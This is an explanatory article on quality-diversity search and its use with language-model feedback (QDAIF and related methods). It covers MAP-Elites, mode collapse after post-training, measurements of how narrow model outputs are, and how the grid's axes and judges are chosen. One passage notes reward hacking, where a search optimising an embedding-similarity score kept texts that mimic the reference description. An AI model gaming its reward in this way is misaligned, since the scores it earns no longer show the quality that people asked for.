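# Quality-diversity search with AI feedback for generating varied language-model behavior

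## Background: searching for many good answers instead of one

Quality-diversity (QD) search is a family of optimization methods that return a collection of solutions instead of a single best one. Each solution should be as good as possible for its kind, and the kinds should differ along traits the user chooses beforehand. The methods come from evolutionary computation, which develops solutions by copying, altering and selecting them. Researchers first used QD methods on simulated robots and virtual creatures, and since 2023 have also applied them to text, with language models writing and judging the candidates. A varied collection of texts can be useful in itself, but it is harder to tell whether training on one makes a single model's output more varied.

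Ordinary optimization returns the solution that scores highest on a measure of quality. That is enough for someone who needs one solution and trusts the measure. But a writer who asks for story ideas wants several to choose from, and a safety tester learns about only one failure if every search returns the same worst one. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the example of a drug company that wants to see how a drug's performance changes with the size of the molecule and the cost of making it, which the best molecule alone would not show. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, mention that a robot with a repertoire of gaits can switch to another one after damage.

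A less obvious reason to collect different solutions is that a search aimed only at the best one often fails to find it.

### From novelty search to a grid of elites

A search that keeps only what scores better can fail when reaching a good solution requires going through worse ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011) call such problems deceptive, and in *Abandoning Objectives* they give the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them. The way out is to push them together, which the search would discard because it looks like a step backwards.

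Their remedy, novelty search, drops the goal altogether and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviors on record,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor among the current population and a store of earlier novel candidates. Lehman and Stanley tried this on small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The behavior was simply the place where the robot ended up. A rival search rewarded the robot for ending close to the exit, and the harder of two mazes had dead ends that came temptingly near it. Novelty search solved that maze in 39 of 40 runs. The search that rewarded closeness solved it in 3, and selecting robots at random did about as well, with 4.

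This result depended a good deal on the choice of behavior, because a robot that keeps ending up in new places will eventually reach the exit. Pugh and colleagues built longer mazes and tried a different trait, the direction the robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run. Searches driven by that trait alone found the exit less often than searches that simply rewarded closeness to it. Searching for variety therefore helps reach a goal when the chosen trait is related to that goal, and it can hurt otherwise.

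Novelty search also selects solutions for being new, without measuring how good they are. A successor method, novelty search with local competition, reintroduced quality by comparing each candidate only with others that behave like it. Mouret and Clune point out that a single contest for speed would pit butterflies and bacteria against bears. Their own algorithm, MAP-Elites (short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), keeps the local competition but replaces the shifting neighborhoods with a fixed grid. Pugh and his co-authors named this family of methods "quality diversity".

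### How MAP-Elites works

The user supplies two functions. The quality $f(x)$ is a number for each candidate solution $x$. The descriptor $d(x)$ is a short list of the traits that matter, say a robot's height and weight. The user then cuts each trait into intervals, and every combination of intervals makes one cell of the grid. The grid together with the solutions stored in it is the archive. For each cell $c$, the search is after

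$$x_c^{*} = \arg\max_{x \,:\, d(x) \in c} f(x),$$

the best solution whose traits belong in that cell. What the archive actually holds is the best one found so far, which is the cell's elite.

A run begins with a batch of random solutions, each sorted into its cell. The algorithm then repeats four steps until time or money runs out:

1. Select: pick one of the filled cells at random, all with equal chance, and take its elite.
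2. Mutate: make an altered copy $x'$, or combine two elites into one new candidate.
3. Evaluate: compute $f(x')$ and $d(x')$.
4. Insert: if the cell for $d(x')$ is empty, or its elite has a lower quality than $f(x')$, store $x'$ there. Otherwise discard $x'$.

Solutions compete only in the last step, and only with others in the same cell. A mediocre solution of a rare kind therefore stays in the archive and gets as many chances to produce offspring as the best solution there. This indirect procedure is necessary because nobody knows which designs will be, for instance, tall, light and fast until they have been made and measured.

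A stepping stone is an archived solution that leads by mutation to a good solution in another cell. Mouret and Clune looked for stepping stones in an experiment with neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Most elites had parents from nearby cells, but when they traced the full ancestry of four elites picked at random, the lines often ran through distant parts of the grid. On the same task, MAP-Elites found a better single best network than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune describe the draft and its data as preliminary, so this evidence for stepping stones is only suggestive. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, remark that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations. Each evaluation takes far more computation when a language model has to read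 a story than when a small simulation is run.

In a toy example, the archive is a grid with genre (romance or horror) on one axis and ending (happy or tragic) on the other, and each story has a quality between 0 and 1. The archive already holds a happy romance at 0.9 and a tragic horror story at 0.6 when three new stories arrive.

| New story | Quality | State of its cell | Outcome | QD score | Coverage |
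|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 1.5 | 50% |
| Happy romance | 0.8 | elite at 0.9 | rejected | 1.5 | 50% |
| Tragic horror | 0.7 | elite at 0.6 | replaces the elite | 1.6 | 50% |
| Tragic romance | 0.4 | empty | fills the cell | 2.0 | 75% |

The last two columns show the usual measures of success, coverage and QD score. Coverage is the share of cells that are full. The QD score, which Pugh and colleagues use as their main measure, is the total quality of all elites, with empty cells counting as zero. Neither can fall during a run, because a story leaves the archive only when a better one replaces it.

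The happy romance at 0.8 is the second-best of the five stories, but the archive discards it and keeps a tragic romance that scores 0.4. A pool that kept only the three best texts would hold the stories at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its average quality would be 0.8, higher than the archive's 0.67, but it would cover only two cells.

The two measures are best read together. The weak tragic romance added 0.4 to the QD score and the improved horror story only 0.1, so filling an empty cell with a poor solution can raise the QD score more than improving an existing one. Four stories at 0.5 each would also score 2.0. In the smallest of the mazes that Pugh and colleagues used, three runs of MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 cells but scored only about 421,000, 680,000 and 791,000 out of a possible 1,024,000, while most runs passed 950,000. Many of the cells in those three runs held robots that drove around inside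 a dead end in different ways. Some combinations of traits may be impossible, so Mouret and Clune measure coverage using only the cells that a solution could fill.

### Post-training and mode collapse

A language model instead represents variety as a probability distribution. For a prompt $p$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid p)$ to every possible response $y$, and each answer a user sees is one draw from that distribution. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy.

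Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, which is pretraining. Post-training then turns it into something that answers questions and follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning the developers supply example prompts with good responses, and training makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a reward function $r$ scores them, and training shifts probability toward those that scored well. The reward may come from a check on the final answer or from a second model that predicts human preferences. The basic aim is to maximize the expected reward,

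$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p)}\; r(p, y).$$

This formula does not reward variety. If two responses earn the same reward, every way of dividing the probability between them is equally good. If one earns even slightly more, the optimal policy gives it all the probability. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. The result is mode collapse, in which the policy concentrates its probability on a few responses even though others are as good.

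Entropy, $H = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid p)\log \pi(y \mid p)$, is one measure of how varied a policy's responses to a prompt are. With natural logarithms, $e^{H}$ is the number of equally likely responses that would be just as varied. A policy that gives each of four answers 25% of the time has $e^{H} = 4$. If it gives one answer 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, $e^{H}$ drops to about 1.2, although all four answers are still possible. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with "Name a shade of blue" 100 times, and the published figures imply about 18 different shades.

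The best-known large measurement of how similar models' responses are comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind real users make. They turned each response into a vector representing its meaning and compared the vectors in pairs, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. For the 25 models in the main results, the average similarity among a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

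Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity score of 0.8 is less alarming than it looks. Responses to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so the measure gives them a high score even when their ideas differ. They collected pairs of same-prompt responses that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Responses in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. The original study has no human baseline, so it is unknown how people would score on the same requests.

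The critique contains plainer evidence of concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to identify what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. Among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, the share was 85.1%, and $e^{H}$ was 1.86. The models did produce other metaphors, but a user who asked once would seldom have seen them.

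These measurements cover only finished models, so they cannot show that post-training caused the narrowness. Showing that requires comparing the same model before and after post-training. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such pairs on three benchmarks that require a model to call software tools over several turns. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts succeeds. The post-trained models generally scored higher with a single attempt, but the models without post-training often overtook them with up to 128 attempts per task. On WebShop, a simulated online store, post-training reduced the share of tasks that Google's Gemma-4-31B solved only some of the time. Without post-training, the model solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, but none every time. After post-training, it solved 26% every time and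 44% never, so the share it solved at least once was only 56%.

To summarize such curves, Oh and colleagues compute how much a model gains from repeated attempts, relative to its room for improvement:

$$S(K) = \frac{P_K - \bar{P}}{1 - P_1},$$

where $P_k$ stands for pass@k and $\bar{P}$ is the plain average of $P_1, P_2, \ldots, P_{K-1}$.

The "sharpening tax" is this value for the model before post-training minus the value afterwards. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. A positive tax means that the post-trained model gains less from trying again. This does not by itself prove a lower ceiling, because a model that solves nearly everything within two attempts also has little left to gain. The comparison has other limits. The models without post-training used a light software scaffold, which was found to harm the post-trained ones. The developers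 have not fully disclosed their training recipes, so these data cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised fine-tuning. Pass@k also counts only solved tasks, so two models with the same pass@k may differ widely in how many ways they solve them.

### Variety in a population and variety in a policy

An archive and a policy can both be varied, but they lose variety under different conditions. The archive in the toy example keeps its tragic romance, with a quality of 0.4, because only another tragic romance can replace it. If a policy could write only the three archived stories and were trained with their quality values as its reward, writing each a third of the time would give an average reward of 0.67, while always writing the happy romance would give 0.9. Reinforcement learning on that reward alone will favor always writing the happy romance, since there is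 no penalty for leaving the other cells empty. Some methods change the reward to also favor variety within the policy.

An archive can also be full even though the model's usual output varies little. A model that writes a happy romance 97 times in 100 and each of the three other kinds of story once will fill all four cells of the grid after about 180 samples on average. Its archive will then have 100% coverage, the same as that of a model that writes all four kinds equally often. Full coverage means that the search found and kept a text for every cell, but it shows little about what the model will write when a user asks for one story.

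But an archive contains only the stories found during the search, so it can't respond to a prompt that nobody tried. Training a model on the archive is attractive because the model can respond to new prompts. The archive's metrics don't cover those responses, so they can't show whether the training worked. Testing that requires drawing fresh samples from the model before and after training and comparing how varied they are.

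## Quality-diversity through AI feedback, step by step

A simulator can compute a robot's quality and traits, but there is no formula for how good a short story is or how far it leans towards horror. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF; Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the MAP-Elites loop but uses language models to write the candidates, rate their quality and sort them by their traits into the archive's cells. Other researchers had already used language models to mutate and rate texts. QDAIF added the use of a language model to measure the traits.

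Aleph Alpha, the company that supplied most of the models, published an early account, *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, in May 2023. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2024) published the conference version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### How QDAIF fills an archive

The simplest experiment collects short opinions about eating vegetables that vary in a single trait, how positive the opinion is. A run starts from three seed texts that the researchers wrote by hand. One recommends vegetables, one complains about their taste, and one is neutral.

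A model with 13 billion parameters writes the candidates. Its prompt contains three example texts, each introduced by the line "Here is a random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The line appears once more after the last example, and the model continues with a new text of the same kind. This few-shot prompting works even with a model that was not trained to follow instructions, because the model only has to continue a pattern. For the first 50 iterations, the examples are the seed texts. After that, they come from the archive, so a new candidate usually has three elites as parents.

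The judge is a second model, with 70 billion parameters and extra training in following instructions. To measure quality, the algorithm shows it the candidate and a yes-or-no question. For opinions, the question is whether the text is about someone liking or disliking vegetables. For stories, it is whether the text is a high-quality short story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician. The story prompt also describes a good story as one that flows well, has an interesting plot and doesn't repeat itself.

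The algorithm doesn't use the answer itself, which would give nearly every decent text the same quality and leave the elites nothing to compete on. It uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words. Aleph Alpha describes the resulting score as a normalized probability, which for two answers means

$$f(x) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}})}}.$$

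If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, the quality is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. The remaining probability of 0.2 is spread over other words and is ignored.

The trait comes from the same calculation with two opposite labels. For opinions,

$$d(x) = \frac{p_{\text{positive}}}{p_{\text{positive}} + p_{\text{negative}}},$$

and for stories the labels are "horror" and "romance", or "happy ending" and "tragedy". Both $f$ and $d$ therefore lie between 0 and 1, and anyone who can phrase a question with two answers can define a new axis.

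The next step is to divide the axis into cells. Bradley and colleagues used 20 cells, 0.005 wide at the two ends of the axis and 0.3 wide in the middle, with 14 of them below 0.05 or above 0.95. The narrow cells help because a judge that is fairly sure of a label will often give it a probability close to 1. A mildly positive opinion might score 0.96 and an enthusiastic one 0.999, and 20 equal intervals would put both in the same cell, which can keep only one of them.

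The effect is easier to see in log-odds, $\log\frac{d}{1-d}$, which is the difference between the two log-probabilities. With the uneven intervals, the cell from 0.5 to 0.8 is 1.4 wide and the one from 0.99 to 0.995 is 0.7 wide. With equal intervals, the cell from 0.50 to 0.55 would be only 0.2 wide, and a single cell would hold everything above 2.9.

Uneven cells gave a higher QD score than equal intervals for opinions, but a lower one for the genre of stories. Both differences were statistically significant. For opinions, uneven cells also spread the candidates more evenly, while equal intervals left a cell in the middle empty. For genre, the archive with uneven cells was short of good horror stories. The scores don't settle which archive is more varied, because each adds up quality over a different set of cells, and a grid can score higher simply because its cells are easier to fill.

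Insertion is the same as in MAP-Elites. Suppose a new opinion has $d = 0.975$ and $f = 0.98$. It belongs in the cell from 0.97 to 0.98, and if the elite there has a quality of 0.95, the new opinion replaces it and can serve as an example in later prompts. Each iteration requires one generated text, one judgement of its quality and one judgement of each trait.

### Opinions and stories against four baselines

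Bradley and colleagues ran QDAIF on the vegetable opinions and on stories about a spy and a politician. They sorted the stories by genre in one experiment, by ending in another, and by both in a third, which used a 10-by-10 grid. Each method ran for 2,000 iterations with five random seeds, although the paper's appendix gives 5,000 iterations for that grid.

The four baselines remove different parts of the method:

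- **Fixed few-shot prompt.** The model sees the three seed texts in the same order every time. Any variety comes from random sampling, so this baseline measures what the writer can do without a search.
- **Shuffled few-shot prompt.** The same seed texts appear in changing order. The comparison with the fixed prompt isolates the effect of order, to which language models can be surprisingly sensitive.
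- **Random search.** Every new text joins the pool of possible examples, however bad it is. This tests whether recycling the model's own output helps without any selection.
- **Quality only.** The pool keeps the 100 texts that the judge rates highest. There is selection, but all texts compete with one another, and the cells play no part.

The judge then sorted all the baselines' texts into the same grid, giving every method an archive and a QD score. QDAIF scored significantly higher than all four baselines on opinions and stories. In the workshop version, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) made the more cautious claim that QDAIF led in all but one creative writing domain.

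QDAIF's standard setup scored 84.09 ± 1.91 out of 100 on the grid with genre and ending, according to the paper's appendix. No elite can score above 1, so these runs must have filled at least 84% of the cells on average. Aleph Alpha's earlier experiment generated reviews of the film *Die Hard*, on a grid of 400 cells for sentiment and for how much the review dealt with the characters. QDAIF scored 135.98 ± 7.06, against 41.97 ± 0.92 for the baseline. That version measured quality by how closely a review's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, matched the embedding of a short description. Some texts came to resemble the description more than a review, and the later experiments used the yes-or-no question instead.

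Random search did worst of the baselines overall. Weak texts entered its pool, were reused as examples and led to more weak texts. The quality-only search did not clearly beat the fixed prompt, and on story genre it was often worse. Its scores rose during a run, but the later texts shared phrases and a style. Selecting texts and reusing them as examples therefore doesn't fully explain QDAIF's lead. QDAIF differs from the quality-only search in that a text competes only within its own cell.

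QDAIF has an unfair advantage over these four because it is the only one that uses information about the traits during the search. To address this, Bradley and colleagues added a novelty search that used the same traits from the same judge. One version also rejected texts scoring below 0.8 for quality. On the two-axis grid, this version caught up with QDAIF late in the run, though its results varied more from seed to seed. It was less reliable on the single-axis tasks. Much of QDAIF's gain on the two-axis grid may therefore come from searching for variety along the measured axes while rejecting bad texts, which doesn't require texts to compete within each cell.

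The results give mixed support to the earlier claim that a varied archive helps find the best single solution. QDAIF found the highest-scoring text more often than the quality-only search did for opinions and story endings, but less often on the two-axis grid.

### What human readers found

All the scores so far come from the judge that also steered the search, so Bradley and colleagues asked six people to read some of the texts. For each method and task, they took the run with the median QD score and picked five elites from cells spread along the axis. Two readers rated each text from 1 to 5 for flow, plot, repetition and relevance, and put it in one of three categories, such as positive, negative or neutral. The readers didn't know which method had produced a text, but they weren't independent of the project because all of them were co-authors or colleagues.

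From these ratings the team computed a human QD score. If $\bar q_c$ is the average rating of the texts that a reader put in category $c$, and counts as zero when the reader found none, the score is

$$H = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \bar q_c.$$

A set with top-rated texts in all three categories gets 1.

| Method | Opinions | Story genre | Story ending | Average human QD score | Average rating (1–5) |
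|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.767 | 4.133 |
| Shuffled prompt | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.500 | 0.696 | 3.500 |
| Random search | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.533 | 0.606 | 3.300 |
| Quality only | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 3.533 |
| QDAIF | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.933 | 0.772 | 3.900 |

On average, QDAIF and the fixed prompt are practically tied, at 0.772 and 0.767, but the readers rated the fixed prompt's texts higher, at 4.133 against 3.900. Raising the average rating in one of the three categories by less than a tenth of a point would produce a difference of 0.005. The two readers of a text differed by 0.9 points on average, and each single-task cell in the table is based on five texts from one run.

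The near-tie also combines opposite results. On opinions, the fixed prompt got a perfect score and QDAIF came fourth of five, while on story endings QDAIF was far ahead. The seed texts probably explain part of this. The three seed opinions were one positive, one negative and one neutral, which are the categories the readers used, so a model that imitated the seeds would cover every category. None of the seed stories is a romance, so a search had more to add. But the shuffled prompt used the same seed stories and beat QDAIF on genre, so with samples this small some of the differences may be chance.

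One reason the lead is so much larger when the machine does the scoring is that the two scores count variety differently. If one method fills all 20 cells with texts of quality 0.95 and another fills only 12 at the same quality, their QD scores are 19 and 11.4. The readers, however, saw only five texts from each method, and where a method had left one of the chosen cells empty, the team substituted a text from the nearest full one. The readers also had only three categories to fill, so a method with many gaps could do as well as one with none, provided that its texts ranged from one end of the axis to the other. The human study didn't include the grid with two axes, which has the most room for gaps.

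This makes the human score too coarse to detect some real differences in coverage. That coarseness doesn't explain why readers preferred the fixed prompt's texts, and the judge's quality criterion is a more likely cause. For opinions, the judge assessed only whether the text was on topic. A text that repeats one sentence about vegetables is on topic, and QDAIF's opinions often repeated phrases, which readers were instructed to take into account. A search also keeps texts that the judge overrates, and the judge's highest scores had little relation to human ratings.

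In two side experiments, the machine and human scores disagreed. When QDAIF started without hand-written seed texts, its QD score remained comparable, but the human QD score fell from 0.772 to 0.383 and the average rating from 3.9 to 2.2. In the other experiment, the team replaced the 13-billion-parameter model that wrote the stories with larger ones on the genre task. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, ended with a lower QD score than the others, but readers gave its stories an average rating of 4.03, compared with 3.43 for the smallest.

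The human study gives better support to the judge's sorting. The judge agreed with a reader about a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same category, the judge matched them 82% of the time, and 95% of the time if that category wasn't the neutral one. The archives therefore range from opinions people find negative to ones they find positive, and from horror to romance. The study tested three broad categories, so it can't show whether a reader would notice the difference between neighboring cells out of 20.

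QDAIF's advantage in filling the judge's grid is well supported for these tasks and models. It also did better on average than three of the four baselines in the human evaluation. But there is no good evidence that its texts gave readers a better selection than those from a fixed prompt with three well-chosen examples.

### Poems written and judged by GPT-4

The second version of QDAIF uses the model's written answers instead of the probabilities. Bradley and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write poems and to judge them. The archive is a grid of five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) and five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective). GPT-4 chooses the closest genre and tone for each poem, so nobody has to decide where to divide an axis into bins. It also rates each poem's quality from 1 to 10, so the maximum QD score across the 25 cells is $25 \times 10 = 250$.

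Whole-number ratings lead to many ties. A new poem that ties with the elite in its cell has a 50% chance of replacing it, which keeps the search from getting stuck with the first poem to reach a given rating. The ratings were quite stable, with repeated judgements of the same poem differing by at most one point.

The mutation also differs, because GPT-4 can follow instructions. It is given one poem from the archive and prompted to write a new one, inspired by the first, in a different genre and tone. The search starts from a reflective haiku about rain and green fields and runs for 200 iterations. In one of the two main baselines, GPT-4 is prompted 200 times for an excellent poem, with no mention of genre or tone. In the other, it is given the rewriting instruction but always with the original haiku.

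| Method | QD score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random poems | 76 | 67–85 |
| Rewriting one fixed seed | 99 | 72–117 |
| QDAIF | 130 | 118–145 |

If the elites had an average rating of 8, a score of 130 would mean about 16 filled cells, and a score of 76 would mean between 9 and 10. The difference between the first two rows suggests how much asking for something different can raise the score by itself, though the interval for the fixed seed is wide. The remaining gain came from using new poems as starting points. Part of the reason may be that an instruction to depart from a reflective haiku always steers the model away from the same genre and tone, whereas changing the parent poem allows every kind of poem.

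Bradley and colleagues ran each method only three times. They report that QDAIF's lead was significant at the 0.05 level in a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranking of the runs. With so few runs, the smallest p-value a one-sided version of this test can give is 0.05, and that requires every QDAIF run to beat every run of the other method. The lead was wider when the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the poems and GPT-4 still judged them.

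Even so, QDAIF left some cells empty, including ones for limericks. Naming a target genre and tone in the rewriting instruction filled them, but asking GPT-4 directly for each kind of poem did equally well.

No human ratings support the poetry scores, and some of GPT-4's judgements look doubtful. One published example, a romantic "sonnet" rated 7, is far shorter than a sonnet's 14 lines. The result shows that the search found more kinds of good poem, as judged by GPT-4.

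A small coding experiment allows a check on variety that doesn't depend on the judge's labels. GPT-4 had to write a function that sorts a list without using Python's built-in sorting commands. QDAIF, with axes for readability and efficiency, scored only slightly higher than repeated requests, 47 against 43 out of 90, and both methods filled six of nine cells. But QDAIF produced a much wider mix of algorithms. Of 100 programs from repeated requests, 95 used bubble sort, a simple and slow method. Of QDAIF's 100 programs, 47 used bubble sort, 20 insertion sort, 19 quicksort, 12 selection sort and 2 merge sort.

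This raises $e^{H}$, where $H is now the entropy over sorting methods, from about 1.3 to 3.8 equally common methods. Correctness barely changed, with 77 of QDAIF's programs passing the tests compared with 78 of the others. The QD score understated the gain in variety because its axes didn't distinguish between sorting algorithms. The result comes from only one programming problem, and the rewriting instruction explicitly asked for a different approach, but it is the clearest sign in the paper that the search can change what the model produces.

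### A rerun in 2026

These results come from 2023 models. The model that wrote the stories could only continue a pattern, while a current model will write a tragic romance on request. That could make the search less useful to someone who already knows which kinds of text to ask for. But models still produce the narrow range of text that QDAIF was meant to widen. For example, they often compare time to a river.

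Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, used QDAIF as the main baseline for their own method, QD-LLM. QD-LLM's archive stores each text with a prompt embedding, a block of about 32,000 numbers that goes in front of the model's input and influences what it writes. Mutation adds random noise to those numbers or pushes them towards a thinly filled part of the archive, leaving the model itself unchanged.

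Guo and colleagues also measure variety without a language-model judge. For creative writing, they combine a two-dimensional map of the texts' meanings with formulas for sentiment, formality and readability. For code, they combine a similar map with measures of length, complexity and programming style. On two sets of programming problems and a creative writing task, they report 46.4% higher coverage and a 41.4% higher QD score than QDAIF over 30 runs.

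The number of runs is a clear improvement on the original experiments. But Guo and colleagues had a stake in the result because they were comparing an older method with their own. They also chose the axes to suit a method that can steer towards empty regions of them, whereas QDAIF was built around traits that a judge can recognize, such as genre or the kind of ending. The models they name, including Llama-3-70B and a version of GPT-4-turbo from April 2024, were about two years old by then. Their main comparison is between two ways of filling an archive, so it doesn't address the closest result in the original study, the near-tie between QDAIF and a fixed prompt among human readers.

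## Choosing the axes of variety and trusting the judge

An archive preserves only the differences that its axes measure. On a grid of genre and ending, a tragic romance about a spy falls in the same cell whether the spy or an outside narrator tells it, so the search keeps only one version. Within each cell, a long search also favors texts that the judge overrates.

### Axes that people write

Usually, a person chooses an axis by thinking of a pair of opposites for the judge to score. An appendix to *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports one run of QDAIF for each of five more axes, all on the stories about a spy and a politician.

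| Axis | QD score (out of 20) | What the stories were like |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person or first-person narration | 16.6 | Clear change of pronouns, some empty cells near the ends |
| Historical or science fiction | 18.9 | Clearly futuristic at one end, often no recognizable period at the other |
| Hero spy or hero politician | 19.6 | All cells full, but some stories leave out the other character |
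| For adults or for children | 17.7 | Clear change of theme, two empty cells |
| Poetic or formal tone | 12.7 | Many poetic cells empty or weak |

The hero axis got the highest score and had the most obvious defect. Someone who asks for a story about a spy and a politician will probably want the two to interact, but many of the stories concentrated on the hero and neglected the other character. The axis didn't measure interaction, so the search didn't select for it. The judge also contributed to the problem, because it gave the elites an average quality of 0.98 even though its quality question mentioned both characters.

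The vague historical stories probably have a different cause. The score compares only the probabilities of two labels, so a story without futuristic technology can count as historical just because "science fiction" fits it even less.

Adding an axis for everything a reader might care about soon becomes impractical. Five axes with ten intervals each make 100,000 cells, and QDAIF's main experiments generated only a few thousand texts per run.

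### Axes that a language model proposes

A language model could choose the axes. Given a description of the task and the axes already in use, it would propose a new trait with labels for the judge. Bradley and colleagues suggest this but tested only whether a search can use an axis added partway through. They started with genre or ending alone and added the other trait after 1,000 of 2,000 iterations. The final QD scores came close to those of a search that had used both axes from the start, and the best single story was more often better. Replacing ending with genre halfway through also helped, but replacing genre with ending made no notable difference. The researchers picked both traits themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would propose good ones.

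*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) goes further by having a language model write the success test, several quality functions and the descriptors. The paper describes the success test as relatively easy to write, but calls finding the best descriptor on the first attempt "tricky". A descriptor can look relevant but neither lead the search to new solutions nor produce variety useful for the task, as with the direction a robot faced in the mazes of Pugh and colleagues. The method therefore limits the possible descriptors and tries them one after another.

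### Axes learned from judgements of similarity

People can often tell which of two things is more like a third without being able to name the trait they are using. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, built a method, QDHF, that turns such judgements into axes. An evaluator sees a reference solution $x_1$ and picks the more similar of two others. A feature extractor converts each solution into a list of numbers, and a linear projection reduces the list to a few coordinates $z$, which become the axes of the archive. If the evaluator picked $x_2$ over $x_3$, training adjusts the projection to reduce

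$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $m$ is the margin by which the similar pair should be closer. With a margin of 0.5 and distances of 0.4 and 0.6, the loss is 0.3, and training moves $z_2$ closer to $z_1$ and $z_3$ further away. The loss reaches zero once the two distances differ by 0.5.

The first judgements are about random solutions, which are mostly poor. QDHF therefore collects more judgements on solutions from the growing archive, refits the projection and restarts the search from the current solutions with the new axes. Ding and colleagues compared this with learning the axes once at the start, and with AURORA, an earlier method that compresses the robot's data without similarity judgements. In two tasks, a robot arm and a maze, the true trait was a position, so they could sort every method's solutions into the same grid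 and compute QD scores, both for everything the search had found and for the final archive alone.

| Source of the axes | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Judgements collected once | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| AURORA (incremental autoencoder) | 53.0 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 19.4 |

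QDHF found almost as much as a search given the true positions, the result Ding and colleagues emphasize. But the learned grid discarded much of what QDHF had found, and in the maze its final archive was no better than the archive built from judgements collected only once. Discarded candidates are therefore worth saving when the axes are learned.

In these two tasks, a formula simulated human judgements by comparing true positions. In a third task, which varied the output of an image generator, the judgements came from DreamSim, a model trained on human similarity ratings. DreamSim also measured the variety of the results, so that measurement isn't independent evidence that QDHF's images were more varied. A blind user study provides better evidence. For prompts about a single subject, users judged QDHF's images more diverse in 66.7% of responses and the ordinary generator's in 24.8%. They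 also preferred QDHF's set by 58.4% to 31.9%.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learns descriptors by asking for feedback, and reports that they match human requirements better than descriptors learned from data alone. Its tests used a standard suite of QD benchmarks.

Other researchers have tried to do without judgements. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) represents a controller by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, then compresses that record into a few axes. The experiments cover simulated control tasks. A text has no such record, so automatic axes for text usually start from an embedding.

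### Distances between embeddings

Guo and colleagues got axes from embeddings by reducing vectors of 768 numbers to two coordinates with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighboring points together. They fitted UMAP once per task on 1,000 reference texts and then kept it fixed, so that a text would get the same coordinates in every run. The drawback is that the reference texts determine which differences the coordinates show, and a new kind of text may be placed misleadingly. The coordinates also have no names, so a user can't, for example, look up horror stories.

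Another way is to compare a text's vector with the vectors of two opposite descriptions, such as "This is a positive opinion" and its negative counterpart. Bradley and colleagues tested this on the opinions about vegetables. They also replaced the quality question with an embedding score, the similarity between the text and the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". As with the film reviews, the highest-scoring texts came to resemble the description, a simple form of reward hacking. In the standard setup, readers rated texts selected by the embedding score 1.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts selected by the yes-or-no judge. Texts selected by the judge were also rated higher in the three other setups.

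The embeddings did less badly at sorting texts into categories than at measuring quality. Averaged over the four setups, readers agreed with the embedding's category 67.5% of the time and with the judge's 77.5%. Each setup contributed only five texts, so this difference may be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence against using embedding similarity to measure quality, but much weaker evidence against using it for the axes.

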